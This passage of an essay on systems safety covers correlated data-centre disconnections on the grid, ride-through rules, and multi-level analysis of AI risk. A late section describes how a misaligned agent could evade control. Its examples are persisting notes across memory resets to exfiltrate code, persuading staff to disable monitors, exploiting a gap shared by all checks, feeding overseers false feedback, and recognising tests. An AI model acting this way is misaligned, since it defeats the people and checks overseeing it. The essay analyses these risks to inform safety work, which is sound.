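Shared settings can turn a small risk at each site into a large one for the grid. Suppose 30 data centres use 50 MW each, and each has a one-in-100 chance of leaving the grid during a disturbance. If they react independently, three or more leave together in about one disturbance in 300, and the loss of all 30 is practically impossible. If they all have the same controls and experience the same dip, all 30 leave in one disturbance in 100, and the grid loses 1,500 MW. The average loss is 15 MW per disturbance in both cases, so the average alone doesn't reveal the difference.

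Real sites vary more than this. In the 2024 event, NERC found many differences in how sites responded, depending on their equipment and their owners' choices. Some returned to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered, while others, which had a flywheel and a diesel engine, typically needed someone to reconnect them by hand. Still, 84 per cent of the lost demand disconnected at the same voltage dip.

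Settings can become similar without anyone planning it. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's association, told Texas's grid operator in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that companies had used a NERC standard, PRC-024, as a reference for their voltage and frequency settings. Each company had a good reason to follow a recognised standard, but this also made their sites more likely to react in the same way.

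### What the control rooms could not see

The human overseers were the control-room operators at PJM and at Dominion Energy, the local utility. They could see the failed line, the voltage, the frequency and the total demand. They did not know how the privately owned backup systems would respond to repeated voltage dips, and NERC wrote that they had not anticipated the loss of demand. Their process model therefore included the data centres' demand but not the rule that would take it off the grid.

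Such losses happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Even with live data from every site, a perfectly attentive operator could only have dealt with the consequences. Planners needed the information months earlier, when they could still have changed a timer or refused a connection.

Grid operators mostly did not have this information. *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*, published by MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, lists poor models of large customers and limited recordings of how they behave during disturbances. NERC learned about the counters by asking the owners after the event. The owners had little reason to report them earlier, since their own sites had no outage.

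The grid and its data centres are a system of systems by Maier's test. The sites could run without the grid for hours, and their owners bought and configured the equipment for their own purposes. New sites keep joining, and nobody designed the sites to disconnect together. The remaining trait, geographical distribution, fits less well. The grid covers half a continent, but the data centres disconnected together partly because so many were in the same area and were exposed to the same voltage dips.

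The 2024 event is the clearest example so far of parts that worked as designed but together produced a hazard. The broken arrestor was a routine fault that a grid should withstand. The event did little harm, so it was closer to a warning than a disaster. The 2026 event is harder to excuse, because NERC had published its review 18 months earlier and a similar loss of about 1,500 MW had occurred in February 2025. By then the interaction was largely understood, and the main problem was that nobody had yet made the owners change their settings.

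### From advice to connection rules

The main remedy is a "ride-through" requirement that sites stay connected during brief disturbances. Regulators and grid operators moved towards such requirements throughout 2026, though most are not yet in force.

| Date | Step | Binding on data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | NERC recommends practices for connecting large customers | No |
| 4 May 2026 | NERC issues an alert with seven "essential actions" for grid companies | No |
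| 16 July 2026 | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) orders NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December | Not yet |
| 1 August 2026 | Ride-through rules take effect in Texas | Mainly on new sites; existing ones must correct certain failures |
| October 2026 | NERC's first standards for data centres pass their final ballot | Not until FERC approves them |
| 16 November 2026 | PJM asks FERC to approve ride-through rules for new and existing sites | From 16 January 2027, if FERC agrees |

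The May alert was a rare step, but companies face no penalty for ignoring its seven actions (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026). NERC addressed it to grid companies because data centres were not subject to its standards. In its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the largest event, FERC wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines provide.

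*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the new NERC standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. According to Uptime Institute's *UII Update 511* (2026), a July draft would have made owners disclose their settings for disconnecting, riding through a disturbance and reconnecting afterwards, which is feedback that planners lacked in 2024. However, PJM expects NERC to put off the ride-through requirements themselves until 2027.

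PJM decided not to wait. One of its directors told a September meeting that operating the grid in this way was "unsustainable", PJM (2026) reported. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from the same month, shows how such a rule works:

- If the voltage falls below half its normal value, a site must stay connected for at least a quarter of a second. The longest dip in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds.
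- Once the voltage recovers, the site must return to at least 90 per cent of its earlier consumption within two seconds.
- It may not leave merely because it has counted a certain number of dips. If its equipment cannot cope without such a limit, it must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

The last condition would barely cover the 2024 sequence of six dips in 82 seconds, and it might not help in a storm that caused seven. The requirements also apply only where the site connects to the grid, and leave the equipment behind that point to the owner. Maier thought designers of such systems could realistically have this kind of influence.

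### What the owners object to

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed parts of these rules, especially in Texas. In its February comments, it argued that backup systems exist to protect equipment and are not "a failsafe for grid operations". Many sites have backup energy for only part of their load, so the coalition proposed that only half of a site's demand should have to ride through a voltage dip.

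The Data Center Coalition objected in August that cooling pumps and fans often have electronic drives that shut down when the voltage falls below about 70 per cent of normal, whereas the Texas rule excuses shutdowns only below 35 per cent. Computers that stay on without cooling will soon overheat. The objection also applies to PJM's draft, which has the same 35 per cent limit.

The coalition also complained that Texas had singled out data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's review partly supports this complaint, since oil and gas sites have caused similar losses elsewhere. But that is a reason to regulate those sites too, and the Texas grid operator has said it intends to propose separate rules for them.

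Owners of existing sites can fairly complain about the cost, because they built to the rules of the time. But exempting them would leave much of the known hazard in place. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts (GW) of large computing sites and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). PJM has proposed giving existing sites a year to comply.

The coalition warns that hurried changes could backfire. If many owners install untested settings to meet the same deadline, their sites could share a new weakness and cause "a greater simultaneous loss of load". Regulators could reduce this risk by having owners test the new settings at a few sites first, though that would take longer.

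Grid companies could take on some of the burden instead. The coalition notes that Texas's grid operator raised its limit for a sudden loss of demand from 2,600 to 3,400 MW after studying the effect of batteries on the grid. But batteries cannot replace ride-through rules indefinitely if the number of data centres keeps growing.

### Electricity, water and emissions

The physical environment is a level of analysis because conditions such as lightning and heat disturb the grid, and because the environment absorbs the effects of the electricity and water that data centres use. These effects build up over years, so they do not trigger control-room alarms.

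The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. It put the resulting carbon dioxide emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling. Generating their electricity consumed about 12 times as much.

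These figures include video streaming, email and much else. AI's share is uncertain, partly because companies rarely report it separately, but it is growing quickly. The Electric Power Research Institute forecasts that AI alone could need up to 50 GW at its peak by 2030, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Drawing 50 GW all year would use 438 terawatt-hours, slightly more than all data centres used in 2024.

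Emissions from data centres depend on how many computing tasks companies run, how much electricity each task takes, and how much carbon dioxide power stations emit per unit of electricity. AI companies largely decide the first two, while utilities and their regulators have more influence over the third. If a company halves the electricity per task but runs three times as many tasks, its consumption rises by half, which can increase total emissions despite the efficiency gain.

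No US body is responsible for the combined effect of data centres on the grid. NERC deals with reliability, while FERC and the state commissions decide who pays (Union of Concerned Scientists, *What Are Data Centers Doing to the Electric Grid?*). The grid operator PJM tried to gain more control over demand with a plan to curtail large customers that had no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A state can restrict data centres within its borders, but companies can then build in a neighbouring state.

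A government could control the total without judging individual data centres. The European Union caps emissions from power stations regardless of who uses the electricity. Similarly, a stock exchange can pause trading without knowing which program caused a fall in prices. Limits on water use need to be more local, because saving water in a rainy region doesn't help a dry one. An authority that issues water permits would have to add up the demand from all the data centres, farms and towns that draw on the same river.

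## The argument for analysing several levels, and the objections

An authority that issues water permits can add up what everyone takes from a river. Most AI systems have nobody in a comparable position, and many do not need one. Whether anyone should study the levels above a single AI system depends on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system is safe to use depends partly on how it interacts with people, other systems and its surroundings.
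2. A person who oversees one system can see and change only some of these interactions.
3. Organisations, regulators and markets set the conditions in which that person works, and the effects of many systems add up beyond any single overseer's view.
4. Evidence that local oversight works therefore cannot establish by itself that the system is safe.

Even when analysing several levels is worthwhile, local oversight may still be the most valuable safeguard in a particular case, as it could have been in Tempe. The argument also assumes that interactions outside the overseer's view could do serious harm. A program that suggests synonyms is unlikely to cause such harm, so there is no need to map its regulators.

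### Are the premises true?

Aviation offers good evidence that safety depends on more than sound parts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. The software worked as specified, but its designers had not dealt with the danger of that sensor failing.

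These were not purely emergent failures, because a sensor gave false readings. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues describe a case that comes closer in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. Two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. Some harms, however, need little interaction. A model that recommends a lethal dose of a drug is dangerous almost anywhere, and the nationality indicator in the Dutch benefits model was unlawful by itself. The first premise therefore needs the word "partly".

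How much an overseer can see depends on how her employer arranges the work. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. An AI tool allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some reportedly signed without opening the attachments. More careful reviewers might have noticed the date, but someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval, so no reviewer, however careful, could have rejected it. The company could prevent a repeat by locking the text after approval, but that decision has to be made at a level above the reviewer.

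Higher levels also affect how well people pay attention. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's first statement stressed that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB found that the car's design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that if such a feature stays in use, it needs better conditions to prevent this. He also adopts Leveson's more general lesson that operator error is a product of its environment. "Product" is too strong for the Uber operator in Tempe, who chose to stream a show, but her employer's decisions made such a lapse more likely to go unnoticed.

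The combined effects of many AI systems are not always dangerous. If a thousand companies use different programs that make unrelated errors, most stay small or cancel out. The danger is greater when systems share a model, a setting or a pool of staff, as San Francisco's robotaxis did. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies held 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. A fault in one of these models could affect thousands of companies on the same day.

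### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Control in this sense requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals, a working feedback loop, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts whose goals fit together well enough. It is always relative to who is in control and at what level.

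The paper's main example is a delivery company. If a driver skids off the road, he has lost control of his truck, but the company can send another truck and still deliver the goods. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company loses control of its deliveries too. If a driver steals the cargo, he has full control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. Control can therefore fail at a higher level even when the person at the lower level still has it.

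They apply this to AI at three scales:

- **Individuals.** In one experiment, people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. An employer might not notice such a loss of skill as long as the assistant kept working.
- **Coordinated groups.** The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, instead of 11. Service then got worse in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again. Many customers had received faster answers while the company was losing its ability to deal with difficult problems.
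- **Humanity.** Societies are resilient partly because their institutions differ and fail for unrelated reasons. If most institutions come to rely on a few similar models, each may be in control of its own work while the world has less to fall back on when a model fails.

An analyst who finds a failure at one level has to work out whether it spreads to other levels. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers.

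The definition is so broad that someone who misses a train has lost control, and so has a government that loses an election. This is a useful reminder that losing control is common and often reversible, but it does not help anyone decide which losses deserve the most attention. To decide that, an analyst also needs to judge how severe a loss would be and whether people could recover from it.

### Where the analysis stops

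A common complaint about systems thinking is that it sets no limit on what to analyse. The radiologist depends on the hospital, the hospital on the power grid, and the grid on the weather. Flemisch and colleagues propose a limit they call "commensurate holism", under which analysts include the system's surroundings up to the scale "beyond which no substantial effects are expected". A power cut could disable the scan-reading tool during an emergency, so the grid belongs in the analysis. The price of copper affects the hospital a little, but an analyst can leave it out.

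This rule can miss hazards because it relies on what analysts already expect. Grid planners in Virginia did not expect data centres to disconnect together, so they could have followed the rule and still left out that hazard.

Dobbe recommends drawing the boundary around conditions that are related to accidents and that the designers have some control over. For software that predicts crime, the boundary would include how the police collected the data, because biased policing can produce biased predictions even if the model works as intended. By the same rule, the hospital's boundary would include its backup generator but not the power station.

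Analysts can use Flemisch's rule to decide how far to look for causes and Dobbe's to decide what they can require people to change. They could add one level at a time and stop when a new level yields no requirement that anyone could carry out. A near miss that starts outside the boundary of the analysis would be a reason to move that boundary.

### Do analysts find more hazards this way?

Supporters of STPA often say that it finds hazards older methods miss, and there is some evidence for this. Teikari reviewed STPA and three older methods for Finland's VTT research centre, with nuclear control systems in mind, and reported that in some systems STPA had found faults the older methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function of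 a system failed. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems with a lot of interacting software.

Other results are less favourable. When researchers applied FMEA, an older method that lists the ways each component can fail, to a car's forward collision avoidance system, they got results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. The first step of an STPA on such a system had identified 14 inadequate commands or events. However, the STPA results already existed when the researchers did the FMEA, and knowing them could have made it more thorough.

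Google's experience suggests that STPA can be worthwhile in a large software company. *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot in which two Google engineers used the method part time for five months to study a service's reliability. They believed their findings could have prevented several serious incidents. But it is easier to see how to prevent an incident after it has happened, and the pilot had no comparison team that spent the same amount of time using another method.

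Counting hazards is also a poor way to compare methods. Suppose experts agree that a system has 20 hazards. One analyst lists 30, of which 12 are on the experts' list, while another lists 15, of which 11 match. The first list is twice as long but contains only one more confirmed hazard, and it has 18 apparent false alarms compared with four in the second. An analyst can also make a list longer by splitting one hazard into three.

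A related objection is that analysts disagree. Researchers tested STPA and two other systems-based methods for reliability (whether people got the same results when they repeated an analysis) and validity (whether their results matched a reference analysis). STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) notes that such methods are becoming more popular, but that little is known about how reliable they are for investigating accidents.

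Working in teams may solve part of this problem. Net-HARMS, one of the methods in that comparison, looks for risks across a network of tasks. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individual participants performed poorly with the method, but their pooled results were much better. Experts also judged that some apparent false alarms might be real risks.

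Pooling the findings of several analysts uncovers more hazards. If each of five analysts independently finds 40 per cent of the hazards, the chance that all five miss a given hazard is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so together they find about 92 per cent. They will find fewer if they share training and blind spots, so a company should include people from different levels, such as an engineer, an operator and someone who handles complaints.

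A team costs more than one analyst, and small organisations may not be able to afford it. If Google's engineers each spent half their time on the pilot, the pilot took about five months of one person's work. That is a small expense for a company whose service has millions of users, but a large one for a clinic with one AI tool. The clinic could start with a rough control structure and add detail only where a mistake could seriously harm a patient. The vendor could also analyse the tool once for all its customers, leaving each clinic to examine its own staffing and procedures.

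Whether people will accept a method also matters, because an analysis that takes months and produces hundreds of scenarios is of little use if nobody acts on it. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Lynas and Haight assessed four methods, including STPA, in three case studies to find techniques that were both effective and acceptable to users.

Most of these comparisons concern technical systems such as brakes and control equipment, so they provide little evidence about whether analysing companies, regulators and markets prevents harm from AI. To test this directly, researchers could give several teams the same AI deployment and have some analyse only the model and its user while others analyse all the levels. A year later, the researchers could record which incidents each team had foreseen.

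### Risks without numbers

STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, which managers often want to know. Dobbe defends this by arguing that a single probability can hide many different dangerous situations. An AI model that rarely makes an error may still make one in the situation where the error would kill someone. Listing such situations first lets designers prevent some of them, whatever their probability.

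But a company with ten hazards and money to fix three still has to choose which ones to fix. Aviation engineers think hard about whole systems, and they also set limits on how often failures may occur. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that such a limit can require that a failure is not expected even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A company can likewise use STPA to find hazards and then estimate their probabilities.

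For instance, if an AI company runs 300 drills in halting a coding agent and every halt comes in time, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one halt in 100 would come too late under similar conditions. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million drills without a late halt. Nobody can get reliable numbers for very rare disasters this way, whichever method they used to find the hazard. The calculation also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in a drill as in an emergency.

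### Responsibility that belongs to everyone

If an accident has causes at six levels, the people at each level can blame the other five. This is a serious objection, because organisations do use complexity as an excuse. It is also unfair to victims if an investigation lists many contributing factors but requires nobody to put anything right.

However, causes and responsibility are different things. Finding fault with Uber's managers does not make the operator less responsible for watching a show, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. An analysis of several levels can also make duties clearer. Dobbe recommends turning each hazard into constraints and assigning each constraint to someone who must enforce it. Carlucci and colleagues searched for unnamed controllers in AI companies, which shows how an analyst can find duties that nobody clearly has.

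A company could name a single person to answer for each constraint, even if several people help meet it, and give that person the authority to stop the system if the constraint fails. This would not settle who deserves punishment after an accident, because that depends on what each person knew and could have done.

### A model that works against every safeguard

Some methods for analysing accidents, such as FRAM, assume that everyone is trying to keep the system safe. STPA does not need this assumption. Mylius used STPA to examine an untrusted agent that might smuggle sensitive code out of an AI company. He found that the agent could store notes in local files, which would remain after someone reset its memory. An analyst can spot this danger without knowing the agent's goals.

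A strategic agent could still do things that are not on the map. For example, it might persuade an employee to switch off a monitor, creating a link between the agent and the monitor that the analyst never drew. The most important objection to the systems-of-systems view is that a capable misaligned model could defeat the safeguards at every level, so researchers should first make sure that the model has the aims they intended.

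This view has a long history in AI safety. Chin and colleagues note that most discussion of losing control to AI concerns capable, misaligned systems. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the central challenge is to make machines' objectives match human values.

Safeguards that work well against accidents can be almost useless against an opponent. Three independent checks can together catch nearly all accidental errors, even if each misses some. But if all three miss the same method of writing harmful code, a model that discovers this method can use it every time. A fourth check helps only if it catches that method, and the model can then look for another.

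The levels may not be independent either. In an AI company, copies of the same model might write the code, monitor other agents, summarise alerts for managers and help draft reports for the regulator. If the model is misaligned, every level above it could receive false feedback. Developers already use AI for part of their oversight. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

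Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the causes, but people might not be able to correct anything after an AI system had taken control. An aligned model could also help with many of the failures at higher levels. It could warn an engineer that the files she wants to delete include the only backups, or tell a commander that the data on a target are ten years old. So there is a good case for working on alignment first.

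Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues for nearly the opposite priority. He was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The report defined an AI system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters, and defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that these definitions leave out the users and their organisation, and confuse safety with the model's reliability.

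He gives the example of a very accurate facial recognition system, which can be dangerous because it reliably helps a government persecute a minority. A weather model, by contrast, can be wrong quite often without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Safety therefore requires designing the whole arrangement, and filters that developers add to a finished model may be inadequate and come too late. He credits the report with recognising the need for system safety, but points out that its summary omits this.

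His criticism works well against anyone who thinks a reliable model is automatically safe, but less well against the argument about misaligned models. An aircraft can tolerate a weather model that makes mistakes because the pilot and the rest of the system can compensate, and the model does nothing to prevent this. A sufficiently capable misaligned model would look for ways to prevent it.

Alignment alone would still not be enough. A model can do exactly what its owner wants and harm other people, as Dobbe's facial recognition example shows. Two aligned models can also harm each other's owners if neither can predict how the other will respond. And someone has to establish that a model is aligned before anyone relies on it. That requires honest testing, outsiders with enough access to check the tests, and managers willing to delay a profitable product if the results are bad. These all depend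 on levels above the model.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses. Someone who fears misaligned AI might also recommend not deploying a general-purpose model. If a model could defeat every safeguard, the companies and governments above it would have to act before it was built or released, because better oversight would not help afterwards.

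How to divide effort between alignment and the other levels therefore depends largely on how soon such a model is likely. Someone who expects one within two years has good reason to put most resources into alignment, or into delaying the model until researchers have solved alignment, while someone who thinks it is decades away will give more weight to failures such as blocked ambulances and false accusations of fraud. Neither expectation would justify dropping either kind of work entirely.

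### How far the approach has spread

STPA is well established outside AI. Engineers developed it for aerospace and now use it in several other high-risk industries. SAE International, which publishes technical standards for vehicles, has issued guidance on applying it.

Aviation regulators also judge safety in context. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately. It assesses a program only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. This approach would be hard to copy for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer does not know everywhere customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications would have to do much of the hazard analysis, and that model developers should work out which general claims about a model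 would help those companies most.

Two engineers examined the AI safety frameworks of companies and governments in 2024 and found nothing about setting safety requirements for the whole system and designing other components to compensate for a weak one. The frameworks mostly relied on testing the model and adjusting it. The closest was a proposal for AI with guaranteed safety, linked to a British government research programme, but it covered only three of the eight steps the engineers consider necessary for a critical system.

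AI researchers have since paid more attention to the wider system. In May 2026, more than 100 experts from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their list included assessing how a company finds and responds to problems, as well as what its models can do. They also set out a separate research area for society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

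The same experts acknowledged that audits of organisations and whole systems were still uncommon. They also published ten principles for managing AI agents, including human oversight and the stability of groups of agents, but described groups of agents as an area of ongoing research. Their priorities are for technical research and exclude policy, so they don't cover what regulators should require.

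The EU's AI Act relies heavily on product safety standards to implement its requirements. Dobbe argues that these standards concentrate on technical measures and will never be sufficient alone. A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool certified under such a standard would still have to check whether its radiologists have enough time for each scan and whether anyone reads their error reports.
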